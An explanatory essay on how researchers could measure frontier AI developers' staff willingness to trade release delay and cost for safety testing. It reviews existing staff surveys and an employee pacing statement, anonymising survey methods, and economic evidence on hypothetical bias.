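Researchers look for such behaviour by adding checks, such as a choice in which one option is better in every respect or an exact repeat of an earlier question. In *Patient and General Population Preferences Regarding the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, a study of prostate cancer, 97.1% of participants passed the first kind of check, and 3.1% based every choice on survival alone. In Forrest's experiment, only 75% of participants passed a repeated-question check. These checks can't show whether an engineer who always chooses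 the test is ignoring the eight-week delay or thinks the test is worth it, so the researcher has to ask her afterwards.

Respondents also substitute their own assumptions for details they don't believe. Anna, the engineer in the earlier example, expected outside tests to overrun. If everyone in the survey assumed that a test would take 50% longer than the card stated, they would read "two weeks" as three. If the survey then estimated that they would wait three weeks, they would actually be willing to wait four and a half. Johnston and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check whether respondents accept the scenario, rather than assume they do because it is accurate. AI staff may be particularly hard to convince, because many of them will have seen real tests run late.

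Staff will also disagree about what a test achieves. One engineer may think an outside test would catch most dangerous abilities, while another may think it would catch hardly any. If the card says only "outside test", $\beta_T$ mixes how much people care about preventing an incident with how well they think the test works. A low figure could then mean that staff are indifferent to the risk or that they doubt the tester, and a company would need to respond to these in opposite ways.

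Putting the chance of an incident on the card helps, but it changes what the test coefficient, $\beta_T$, measures. The incident attribute now accounts for the reduction in risk, so $\beta_T$ measures only what people value in the test beyond that, such as independence or good publicity. A small $\beta_T$ therefore does not show that people think testing is pointless. To price the whole test, the researcher has to add back the value of the lower risk.

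The average delay that staff would accept can also differ greatly from most individuals' limits. In the worked example, 55% of people chose the test at two weeks' delay and 45% at four. The results would be the same if 45% of the staff accepted any delay, 45% accepted none, and 10% would wait up to three weeks. The first and last groups would choose the test at two weeks, but only the first would at four. The model's estimate would still be three weeks, even though 90% of the staff would make the same choice if the test became a little faster or slower.

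Repeated choices by the same person can reveal such groups. Carroll and colleagues used a latent class model, which sorts respondents into groups with different coefficients, and found four groups. In the smallest, with 8% of the participants, the coefficient for non-maleficence was 2.08. By the logit formula, these people would choose a system with that feature over an otherwise equal one 89% of the time. In the largest group, with 47% of the participants, the coefficient was 0.02, which implies a probability of about 50%. The average for the whole sample, 0.14, fits neither group. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the largest group may trust institutions to oversee AI, because responsibility was the one principle its members clearly favoured. But the group's coefficients were near zero on almost everything, which could also happen if people clicked at random.

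Interviews can help explain why people differ. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* reports interviews with US cancer patients about the same trade between speed and evidence that Forrest's team had measured. One patient refused to wait six months for more data. Another saw no reason to hurry a drug through if a safe and effective one already existed, and several said they would accept more uncertainty if they had run out of options. Their willingness to wait depended on what else was available, so a survey that didn't specify the alternatives would have averaged answers to different questions. An engineer asked about a delay could similarly want to know whether customers already have a good model to use in the meantime.

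## What AI developers' staff have been asked, and who answers

No published survey appears to have asked frontier developers' staff to trade safety against delay, money or work, so anyone studying their views has to rely on answers to other questions. Researchers have asked some staff whether companies should carry out various safety procedures, and a nonprofit is asking whether they feel able to report problems. More than a thousand staff have signed a public statement about the pace of AI development. This evidence shows what some staff want, but most respondents gave up little by answering, and nobody knows how well they represent their colleagues.

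### Agreement without a price

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed experts in April and May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked what AGI labs, meaning companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, should do to reduce risk. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 51 of the 92 people invited took part. Of these, 25 worked at AGI labs, 13 in universities and 13 in civil society.

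Participants rated up to 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average rating was 1.39. Ninety-eight percent agreed that labs should assess a model's risks before releasing it, test it for dangerous abilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people can use it, and hire red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. The lowest-rated proposal, that labs should notify each other before releasing powerful models, still averaged 0.4.

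Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied, and 50 of them (98%) supported outside audits. Even if all 41 who didn't reply were opposed, at least 54% of those invited supported audits. The choice of whom to invite matters more, because GovAI looked for people with a record of work on AI safety and governance. Of the 33 participants who agreed to be named, 12 worked for frontier developers, 11 of them at Google DeepMind. The survey therefore can't show what a typical engineer or product manager thought, even in 2023.

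None of the 50 statements listed in *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues' summary of the paper, specifies how much money, staff time or delay a practice would involve. The one on audits reads: "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." An engineer who would wait one day for an audit and an engineer who would wait six months could both strongly agree. If they imagined giving up nothing for the audit, their agreement shows only that they think it has some value. If they imagined giving something up, they think the audit is worth more than that, but the researchers don't know what they had in mind. The choice model described earlier also requires a measure of how heavily people weigh delay, which a survey that never mentions delay can't provide.

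Many respondents probably had little idea of the cost themselves. In early 2023 the developers were still working out how to test for dangerous abilities, and only OpenAI had announced plans for outside audits, as Schuett and colleagues found. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording raised agreement, but they saw this as an advantage because they wanted to find ideas with broad support that others could make more specific.

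A few statements did imply a sacrifice. Respondents strongly supported pausing development if a lab detects "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" (an average of 1.6) and having a "significant fraction" of employees work on safety instead of capabilities (1.7), but each respondent could decide what counted as "sufficiently" or "significant". Support was much weaker, at 0.6, for a rule against releasing models that are much more capable than any existing ones, which would stop a company from selling its biggest advances. Perhaps support falls when the sacrifice is easier to see. Respondents may also have doubted that the rule would make anyone safer, but GovAI did not ask for their reasons.

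Staff of the AGI labs gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people in civil society (1.36). But they gave lower ratings to pausing (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else) and to notifying a government before release (0.5, against 1.5 for academics). The differences on single statements were not statistically significant, and lab staff were slightly more favourable than others to the rule against big jumps in capability. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people are less supportive of a procedure when it would burden their own employer.

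Even the overall difference is less certain than it looks. The significance test appears to have counted every rating as a separate observation, although each person gave dozens. GovAI also took some of its statements from what the labs were already doing or planning, so lab staff may partly have been approving their employers' existing policies.

### Saying it matters, and doing it

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, found signs that some downstream developers, who build software on models trained by others, rate safety procedures as important but leave them out of their own work. They interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 86 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

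In the survey, 96% said it was very or extremely important to check the training data behind a ready-made model. Yet only three of the 18 interviewees described examining a dataset's contents, and five described looking up safety information about a model, while 14 tested the model's safety during development. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers are well aware of safety concerns but often do too little about them at the start of a project, when they choose which model to build on.

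The comparison is rough because the percentages and the interviews come from different groups, and an interviewee may not think to mention everything she does. The survey couldn't resolve this because it covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had brought up. Respondents could also rate everything as important, and they did, with the lowest average for any concern at 4.21 out of 5.

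The developers' explanations are more useful for understanding willingness to pay. In the survey, 83% agreed that a shortage of people made safety work difficult, 74% blamed a lack of money and time, and 64% saw a conflict between safety and performance. These answers suggest that these constraints affect what developers do, but Gao and colleagues did not ask how much more money or time would have changed their behaviour. Respondents also complained about poor documentation, missing benchmarks and unclear rules. A developer who skips a check because the necessary information is unpublished might gladly have spent a day on it, so researchers can't infer low willingness to pay from skipped procedures alone.

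Downstream developers also work under different conditions from frontier staff. One interviewee said their company was small and lacked a big budget, which is not usually a problem at a frontier developer. Gao and colleagues had to rely on what survey respondents said about their own jobs. They removed 42 of the 128 people they had recruited, 15 of them after reading descriptions of their projects.

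### Checking who is answering

Researchers who survey staff at frontier AI companies have to check that respondents work there, preferably without learning who they are. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, developed such a survey with Coventry University. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover which concerns staff are aware of, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and where employees can report them. The topics AIWI lists don't include trading safety against delay.

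AIWI promises full anonymity and says it tracks no IP addresses and uses no cookies. Every question is optional, even the one about the respondent's employer, and people on a work computer can scan a code to switch to their own device. To keep impostors out, AIWI recruits through what it calls "verified entry points", asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, looks for contradictions and monitors how people move through the survey.

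These checks conflict with the promise of anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on survey completion. It may mean that it collects nothing that could identify a person, but a nervous employee can't confirm that. A correct answer to an insider question can also reveal someone's department as well as their employer, if only that department would know the answer. An entry point likewise helps verify people only if the researchers know something about who received the link.

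Weaker checks would protect respondents better but make it easier for outsiders to answer. In a survey with 50 responses, five impostors could shift a result by ten percentage points. GovAI avoided most of this problem by emailing people it had chosen and collecting their names and views in separate forms. That method works only if researchers already know whom to ask, so it would be hard to use with thousands of employees whose jobs are not public.

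AIWI says it will publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet. The respondents may well be more worried than their colleagues. The Information describes AIWI as an organisation that researches and advocates for whistleblower protections, and staff with a concern to report have more reason to answer its questions than staff who are content. AIWI tries to remove one motive for slanted answers by telling respondents that it won't rank the companies, so they can neither help nor harm their employer by making it look better or worse.

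### The nearest thing to a priced question

The closest match to a survey asking frontier AI staff how much they would give up for safety has only been proposed. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that researchers pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months if enough of their peers at other companies make the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or do only safety research at work. A survey beforehand would ask them under what circumstances they would be willing to take part.

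Respondents to such a survey would have to weigh a real sacrifice, months away from their chosen work and possibly the loss of their job. A researcher could vary the number of months, K, between respondents, as in contingent valuation, along with the share of peers who would have to join. Suppose that 20% of staff would stop for three months if a tenth of their peers did, and 60% would if half of them did. Much of the reluctance would then come from the fear of acting alone, and a promise of coordination would persuade more staff than an argument about risk. The answers would concern a slowdown of the whole field, so they would not give a price for one company's outside test.

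The post also explains why the survey would be hard to run. Its author knows of no risk-free way to confirm that someone owns a work email address. Many of the researchers are in the United States on visas, and anyone on an H-1B visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Nobody appears to have run the survey.

Some questionnaires go to the companies rather than their staff. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), for example, asks how much safety testing a company requires before it uses a model widely in-house. This question is about company policy, not what any employee would give up for safety.

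### What a signature shows

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in a public statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. That day the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list of signatories under the same title. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They included 533 staff from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the same total. The list kept growing, and the software developer Simon Willison later quoted a count of 1,324.

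A signature is a stated preference for something quite limited. The statement calls for the ability to slow down later and for a government to support that work, but, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, it does not call on any company to slow down now. In the example of the outside test, this is like asking the engineers whether somebody else should develop a good test in case the company ever wants one. Anna and Ben could both say yes without agreeing to any delay.

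The signatories' comments, which akrolsmir also copied, show that their views differ widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google worries that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wants the industry to put more effort into safety research without doing less research overall. Her colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell calls the attempt to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". These four would probably give very different answers if asked how long to hold a release.

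The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praises the letter's wording for attracting a broad group of signatories. People could sign without believing it was time to slow down and without endorsing a particular view of the danger, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much the signatories would sacrifice.

Signing took a few minutes and may have carried some career risk, though probably little at companies whose leaders agreed. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that both companies responded favourably. Staff at Meta and Google had less reassurance, because Meta declined to comment and Google had not yet replied, although Meta AI's chief scientist also signed. So many Anthropic employees signed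 that some of their colleagues may have found it more awkward not to.

Even so, about 24% of the signatories withheld their names. They may have feared their employer, a future employer, the immigration authorities or hostile strangers online. They preferred to sign anonymously but might have signed by name if that had been the only option, so anywhere from none to all of these 267 signatures may have depended on anonymity. The organisers could have estimated how many did by offering anonymity to only a random half of the staff they approached.

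The signatories selected themselves, and nobody recorded who saw the statement and declined, so the signatures don't measure how many frontier staff support it. If 400 of a company's 4,000 employees sign, support might be 10%, because everyone else read the statement and rejected it, or close to 100%, because the others would agree with it but never saw it or avoid petitions on principle.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. Anthropic had nearly three times as many signatories as Google, which is a far larger company. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, but they may also have followed their founders' example or heard about the statement sooner. The list includes recruiters, an account executive and a content producer as well as people who train models, and many signatories gave no job title. Researchers therefore can't use it to identify the views of those who influence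 releases.

### Why frontier staff are hard to survey

So few people may influence a release that a survey's results can reveal individual answers. Suppose 40 people at a company influence a release, and a researcher reports their answers by department and seniority. If the security team has only one senior manager, colleagues can see exactly what that manager answered. GovAI withheld all of its demographic data and written answers to prevent this, so other researchers can't check whether, for example, managers answered differently from engineers.

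Confidentiality agreements limit what staff can discuss. An employee can probably say how long she would wait for a hypothetical test, but her company may treat the length of the delay caused by its last test as a secret. Without that information, the researcher can't judge whether the delays in the survey are realistic. Past policies may also make staff cautious about harmless questions. According to The Information, OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. The policy caused a controversy in May 2024 and OpenAI has since removed it, but someone who remembers it may not trust a stranger's promise of anonymity.

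Those who do answer may exaggerate to influence the result, like the safety engineer and the product manager in the earlier example. GovAI's respondents may have had the same motive, since GovAI wrote that regulators could use its findings. Employees may also want to make their company look responsible, so they might claim that their team would accept a long delay. Researchers can't correct for these motives by subtracting a standard amount, because the motives raise some people's answers and lower others'.

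A company that surveyed its own staff would probably get more of them to reply than an outside researcher would. It could also use realistic costs in its questions without revealing secrets to outsiders. But employees might give the answers they thought their managers wanted, and the company could withhold a result that embarrassed it.

### Hiding individual answers

Some survey methods let a researcher estimate how many people hold an embarrassing view without learning whether any particular person holds it. Suppose a company has promised to have outsiders test its models, and a researcher wants to know how many of its staff would agree with the statement "I would skip the outside test to avoid a two-week delay." Suppose also that 200 employees take part and 30% of them would skip the test.

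In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides the employees into two groups of 100. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I prefer to work in the mornings", and each person reports only how many of them are true for her. The other group sees the same four statements and the one about skipping the test. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the sensitive statement must account for the difference:

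$$2.2 - 1.9 = 0.3, \text{ or } 30\%$$

The harmless statements hide each person's answer, but they also add noise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}} \approx 0.14$$

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 2% to 58%. The method also doesn't protect anyone who reports that all five statements are true, so the researcher has to choose harmless statements that few people would say are all true.

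Randomised response adds less noise. Each employee privately rolls a die. She answers "yes" if it shows 1 and "no" if it shows 6, whatever she really thinks, and tells the truth if it shows 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody else knows whether a "yes" came from her or from the die. If $\pi$ is the share who would skip the test, the expected share of "yes" answers, $\lambda$, is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{6} + \frac{4}{6}\pi, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{\lambda - 1/6}{4/6}$$

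If 73 of the 200 employees say "yes", then $\lambda$ is 0.365 and the estimate of $\pi$ is again about 30%. Its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.365 \times 0.635 / 200}}{4/6} \approx 0.051$$

This gives an interval of about 20% to 40%. The table compares both methods with a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

| Method | 95% interval with 200 people | People needed to match the direct question |
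|---|---|---|
| Honest answers to a direct question | 24% to 36% | 200 |
| Randomised response | 20% to 40% | About 500 |
| List experiment | 2% to 58% | About 3,800 |

The direct question is the most precise only if people tell the truth. Suppose a third of those who would skip the test deny it. The direct question would then give an estimate of about 20%, with an interval of roughly 14% to 26%, which excludes the true figure. Randomised response would give a wider interval, but it would probably contain the true figure.

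Small companies gain much less from these methods. If all 40 people with a say in a release answered a direct question honestly, there would be no sampling error, but with randomised response the die rolls would still add noise. If 12 of the 40 would skip the test, the interval would extend about 17 points on either side of the true 30%. To learn how the share changes with the length of the delay, the researcher would need a separate estimate for each length. She would have to divide the 40 people into smaller groups or have each person roll the die many times, and many answers from one person would gradually reveal that person's real view.

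Respondents also have to trust the procedure and follow it. In the example, if a particular employee answers "yes", the probability that she would skip the test rises from 30% to 68%, so the researcher still learns something about her. Some people will refuse to say "yes" when the die shows 1, which lowers the estimate.

Randomised response could still ease the conflict in AIWI's survey between protecting respondents and verifying them. Researchers could confirm that an employee works at a frontier developer, and even know her name, without being certain what she thinks about a sensitive question. But somebody would know she took part, which may be enough to deter the staff whose answers would be most useful.

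## The gap between stated and actual willingness to pay

An anonymous survey can remove an employee's reasons to lie, but she may still be wrong about what she would do. An engineer may believe that she would hold a release for three weeks, then vote to ship after one. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias and have often measured it among people buying ordinary goods or paying for environmental improvements. Nobody appears to have measured it for safety procedures at frontier developers, so researchers who want to adjust a survey of AI staff for it have to use a correction from these other studies.

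### How researchers measure it

Measuring hypothetical bias takes two values for the same good, one from people who only say what they would pay and one from people who have to pay it. Suppose a researcher shows 200 people the same electric juicer. Half of them state the most they would pay, knowing that no sale will follow. The other half also state a maximum, but the researcher then draws a price at random. Anyone whose maximum is at least as high as the drawn price must buy the juicer at that price, and nobody else may buy it. A person's answer affects whether they buy but not what they pay, so they have no reason to give a false figure. If the averages are $15 and $10, the ratio of stated to real willingness to pay is 1.5:

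$$R = \frac{\text{average stated willingness to pay}}{\text{average real willingness to pay}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no hypothetical bias, and a ratio above 1 means that people overstated what they would pay.

To isolate the effect of real money, a study must use the same payment rule for hypothetical and real values. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003, working paper) discusses an experiment that used an open question for the hypothetical values and an auction for the real ones. For willingness to accept, the two differed by factors of about 26 and 28. Because the rule also changed, nobody can tell how much of that gap came from the lack of real money.

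Measurements of "real" payments have weaknesses too. Crane (2018), in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, quotes the economist Wuyang Hu, who points out that participants sometimes know researchers are watching them and that a classroom set up as a shop differs from a real one. Hu thinks the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

### What the meta-analyses found

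Economists long believed that people overstate their willingness to pay by a factor of two or three. The expert panel that the US government convened after the Exxon Valdez spill suggested dividing hypothetical values by two. The published version of *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) challenged this belief. It started from 59 studies with both stated and real values, and kept the 28 that measured willingness to pay in money and used the same payment rule for both.

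Later researchers pooled more studies. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019), from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, covered both private goods and public ones, such as environmental protection, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt covered only consumer goods and services. Penn and Hu (2018) reviewed more than 500 articles to find their sample for *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*.

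| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Ratio of stated to real value |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | Median 1.35, mean 2.60 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 comparisons | Median 1.41, mean 2.11 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 comparisons | Average 1.21 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | Average of almost 2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from a few very large ratios. In Murphy's data, the ten largest averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54. The ten raise the mean but hardly affect the median. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which also reduces the influence of extreme values. For three studies with ratios of 1, 1 and 8, the mean is 3.3, the median is 1 and the average of the logarithms corresponds to a ratio of 2. Schmidt and Bijmolt also left out two comparisons in which stated and real values differed by a factor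 of eight or nine.

Some of the pooled surveys had already tried to reduce the bias. Atozou and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.08 for comparisons that used such a remedy and 1.58 for those that didn't. The ratio for a survey with no remedy should therefore be closer to 1.58 than to the overall median of 1.41.

The format of the question seems to matter, but researchers disagree about how. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the ratio of stated to actual willingness to pay was about 11% higher with indirect methods, mainly choice experiments, than with direct questions. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with "choice-based" methods, but they included simple yes-or-no questions in that category, which Schmidt and Bijmolt counted as direct. This difference explains only part of the conflict, because Penn and Hu looked at choice experiments separately and also found that they reduced the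 bias.

Other factors are equally unsettled. Murphy and colleagues found larger gaps among students, Schmidt and Bijmolt found smaller ones, and Penn and Hu found that students were no less reliable than other people. Penn and Hu found more bias for public goods, while the medians in Atozou's data were almost identical for private goods (1.41) and public goods (1.39). Murphy and colleagues point out that researchers have no comprehensive theory of hypothetical bias to guide which factors they include, and that their own results changed with the model they used. This makes it hard to predict the gap for a group that nobody has studied, such as AI staff.

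### Warning people in advance

Researchers can try to prevent the bias by telling respondents about it, a method called cheap talk. A full script explains that people often say they will pay more than they really do, suggests why, and asks respondents to answer as if the choice were real because exaggerated answers could mislead decision-makers. A script for AI staff might remind them that delaying a release means explaining the delay to customers and leaving other work undone.

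Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowered stated values by about 20% on average. Crane's article about their earlier meta-analysis reports a 41% reduction in the difference between stated and real values. The two figures are consistent. If people state twice what they would pay, removing 41% of the difference lowers the ratio of stated to real value from 2 to 1.59, so the stated value falls by about 20%. Atozou and colleagues similarly estimate that cheap talk lowers the ratio by about 25%.

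Single studies are much less consistent. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (2025), examined 12 choice experiments that tested cheap talk and published their scripts. Three found it effective, four had mixed results and five found that it didn't work. One of the five, a Japanese study of mandarin oranges, had found no hypothetical bias to reduce. This fits Penn and Hu's finding that cheap talk works better when the bias is larger. The scripts also varied widely. Only about 10% of the 172 articles that Xhakollari and colleagues reviewed used all three parts of a cheap talk script.

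Lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. The three studies that found cheap talk effective compared answers given with and without the script, but didn't check either set against real payments. If engineers were already answering accurately, a script that lowered their answers by 20% would make those answers too low. Xhakollari and colleagues therefore want more studies to include a group whose choices are real. They also cite evidence that cheap talk works best on people who know little about the good, so it may have less effect on staff who have worked on many releases.

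### Asking how sure people are

A certainty follow-up corrects answers after people have given them. Each person who votes "yes" rates how sure she is, for example from 0 to 10, and the researcher counts the less certain yeses as noes.

In the earlier invented survey of 400 engineers, the median was 3.2 weeks. Suppose that counting only people who rate their certainty at 6 or more lowers the shares who would wait one, two, four and eight weeks to 75%, 55%, 30% and 10%. The median is then 2.4 weeks. Raising the cut-off to 8 might lower the shares to 70%, 45%, 25% and 5%, and the median to 1.8 weeks. An outside test that takes two weeks would have majority support with the first cut-off but not with the second. Without real decisions to compare with, the researcher can't know which cut-off is right.

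Certainty follow-ups have performed well on average. According to Crane, they removed 99% of the difference between stated and real spending. In the model of Atozou and colleagues, they cut the ratio of stated to real spending by about 47%. That would overcorrect, lowering the median ratio for surveys without a remedy from 1.58 to 0.83. The method can only lower the result, because it counts uncertain yeses as noes but leaves uncertain noes alone. An engineer may also be unsure because she doubts the tester's competence, and that doubt is weak evidence of whether she would pay for a test she trusted.

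### Making the answer count

People have more reason to answer carefully if they believe their answers will affect a real decision, a belief economists call consequentiality. A researcher can encourage it by explaining how decision-makers will use the results, or can ask respondents afterwards whether they believed the survey would matter and analyze those who did separately. Crane reports that the method removed 95% of the gap between stated and actual willingness to pay. Atozou's data provide much less evidence, because only 17 of the comparisons included an explicit question about consequentiality.

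In theory, consequentiality works because a false answer could harm the person who gives it. A resident who votes for a new park has to pay the tax if the vote passes. An engineer who votes for a three-week delay may lose nothing, because the company bears most of the loss. Telling her that executives will read the results could encourage her to exaggerate, as the safety engineer in the earlier example did when she wrote "twenty". The survey needs to make both her influence and her own share of the loss believable, perhaps by stating that the extra testing time will come out of her own team's schedule.

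Corrections made after people answer, including certainty follow-ups and questions about consequentiality, may also work less well for public goods. Estimates from Atozou and colleagues imply that these corrections cut the ratio of stated to actual willingness to pay by about 55% for private goods but only 29% for public ones. AI safety tests are partly a public good, so the 29% figure is probably the better guide.

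Remedies may look especially effective because researchers tend to test them where the bias is large. In nine studies that Murphy and colleagues examined in their working paper, the average ratio was 5.42 without a remedy and 1.59 with one. All nine found an improvement, but an untreated ratio of 5.42 is unusually high, and a survey with an untreated ratio of 1.35 has much less bias to remove.

### Combining survey answers with real choices

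Researchers can also correct a survey by fitting one statistical model to both its answers and real decisions. The survey can vary delay while holding everything else fixed, which is rare in real releases, and the real decisions show how people choose when the delay will actually happen.

Suppose the release plans differ in whether they include an outside test ($T$), how many hundreds of hours of engineers' time they need ($H$) and how many weeks they delay the release ($D$). The value of plan $j$ is

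$$V_j = \beta_T T_j + \beta_H H_j + \beta_D D_j$$

The joint model starts by assuming that people give these features the same weights in both settings. It uses the earlier logit formula for the survey answers, and the same formula with one addition for the real choices:

$$ P_j^{\text{real}} = \frac{e^{\lambda V_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda V_k}}$$

The scale parameter, $\lambda$, measures how closely real choices follow these weights compared with survey answers. Only the relative scale matters, so the researcher fixes the survey's scale at 1. If $\lambda$ is below 1, things the researcher hasn't measured, such as a server failure or an angry customer, influence real decisions more than they influence survey answers. The researcher estimates the three weights and $\lambda$ from both sets of choices at once.

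Different coefficients don't by themselves show hypothetical bias. Suppose that fitting each source separately gives these results:

| Source | Outside test | 100 hours of work | Week of delay | Willingness to pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 3 weeks |
| Real choices, company A | 0.30 | −0.025 | −0.10 | 3 weeks |
| Real choices, company B | 0.30 | −0.025 | −0.20 | 1.5 weeks |

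Staff at companies A and B might give the same survey answers but make different real choices. If company A's coefficients from real choices are all half as large as the survey's, a scale of $\lambda = 0.5$ accounts for the whole difference, and willingness to pay is unchanged. Real choices there are less predictable, but staff value the test as they said they would. If company B's coefficients for the test and the work halve but the one for delay doesn't, a week of delay matters twice as much relative to the other features as it did in the survey. No value of $\lambda$ can account for that, and willingness to pay is half what the survey implied.

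A likelihood ratio test shows whether such a difference could easily be due to chance. The researcher fits the survey data alone, the real data alone and then both with shared weights, and records the log-likelihood of each model, a measure of how well it fits. The test statistic is

$$LR = 2\left[(LL_{\text{survey}} + LL_{\text{real}}) - LL_{\text{joint}}\right]$$

The separate models have six coefficients in total, and the joint model has four parameters (three weights and a scale), so the researcher compares the likelihood-ratio statistic with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold is 5.99. If the log-likelihoods are −2,700 and −300 for the separate models and −3,004 for the joint model, the statistic is 8, and the researcher rejects the assumption of shared weights. She can then give delay a separate weight in the real choices and keep the other weights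 shared.

Comparing the weights implied by survey answers with those implied by past releases would be difficult at a frontier developer. With a dozen releases, the test could easily miss a large difference, so a non-significant result would not show that the weights are the same. The company may also have waited longest with the models that worried it most, which would make it look more willing to delay than it was. Executives usually make the real decisions, while the survey answers come from many employees, so a difference in weights might mean that executives and engineers disagree, even if both would do exactly what they say.

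### Correcting the three-week estimate

Without real choices to combine with the survey, a researcher can only divide the stated value by a published ratio. For the invented estimate of three weeks, the results are:

| Ratio | Origin | Corrected willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | Average for consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt | 2.5 weeks |
| 1.35 | Median, Murphy and colleagues | 2.2 weeks |
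| 1.58 | Median without a remedy, Atozou and colleagues | 1.9 weeks |
| 2 | Approximate average, Penn and Hu | 1.5 weeks |
| 2.60 | Mean, Murphy and colleagues | 1.2 weeks |

Leaving aside the engineers' time, the two-week outside test is worth the delay only if the ratio of stated to actual willingness to pay is below 1.5. Published averages and medians fall on both sides of 1.5, so the answer depends on which ratio the researcher chooses.

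Sampling error also remains. With 400 respondents, the original interval was 2.2 to 3.8 weeks. Dividing by ratios between 1.35 and 2 gives a range of 1.1 to 2.8 weeks. This range assumes the survey is fairly typical. The ratios in Murphy's data ran from 0.76 to 25.08, which would put the corrected value anywhere from almost four weeks to less than a day.

### Would AI staff show the same gap?

The stakes in these studies were far smaller than those of a frontier release. The stated values that Murphy and colleagues analysed ranged from 8 cents to $301, with a median of $7.18. The ratio of stated to actual value rose with the stated value. But some of this rise may be a statistical artefact, because a study whose stated value is too high by chance will also have a high ratio. Schmidt and Bijmolt grouped goods by their real value instead, and found that the ratio rose by only about 0.02% for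 each extra dollar.

Neither result can safely be extended to release decisions. The simplest equation that Murphy and colleagues fitted works reasonably well for small purchases, but far outside the data it predicts that people will pay more than they say they would. For a stated value of $300,000, the tester's fee in the example, it predicts a real payment of nearly $1 million.

A wish for social approval could make the gap larger for AI staff than for shoppers asked about a juicer, because safety carries more moral weight. Few people at a company that promises to be careful will want to say that they would skip a safety test to save a week, and some may not want to admit it to themselves. Anonymity makes it easier to tell a researcher, but it doesn't help when people are deceiving themselves.

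The employer usually bears the cost of a safety procedure, so the size of the gap depends on whose decision the researcher compares with the survey answer. If an engineer pays nothing either way, her survey answer and her real vote may be quite similar. But the gap between her answer and the company's decision could be very large, since executives have to account for the lost revenue. The published ratios compare hypothetical payments with real payments by similar people, so they can't correct for a change in who makes the decision.

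Unfamiliar risks might also increase the gap. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's model, people overstate their willingness to pay for specialty goods, which take a lot of effort to evaluate, by 28% when asked directly and 40% when asked indirectly. An outside test for dangerous abilities is at least as hard to evaluate. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found no larger gap for innovative products, and letting people try a product first didn't reduce the gap, so unfamiliarity alone may not explain the result for specialty goods.

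Professional knowledge could narrow the gap. Staff who have worked through several releases know how a two-week delay affects their team, whereas a shopper may never have thought about the price of a juicer. Staff may also have watched their managers make this choice and have a good idea of what they would do in the same position. This is plausible, but none of the four meta-analyses tests it on professionals making decisions at work.

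Fear of seeming obstructive could reduce or even reverse the gap, but only if staff feel it more strongly when answering the survey than when making the real decision. An engineer who suspects that her manager will read her answers might say that she would accept only a short delay, then vote privately for a longer one. If the survey were anonymous and the decision were made in a crowded launch meeting, she might instead ask for three weeks on the form and say nothing in the meeting. People do sometimes pay more than they said they would, as they did in 16 of Schmidt and Bijmolt's 115 comparisons.

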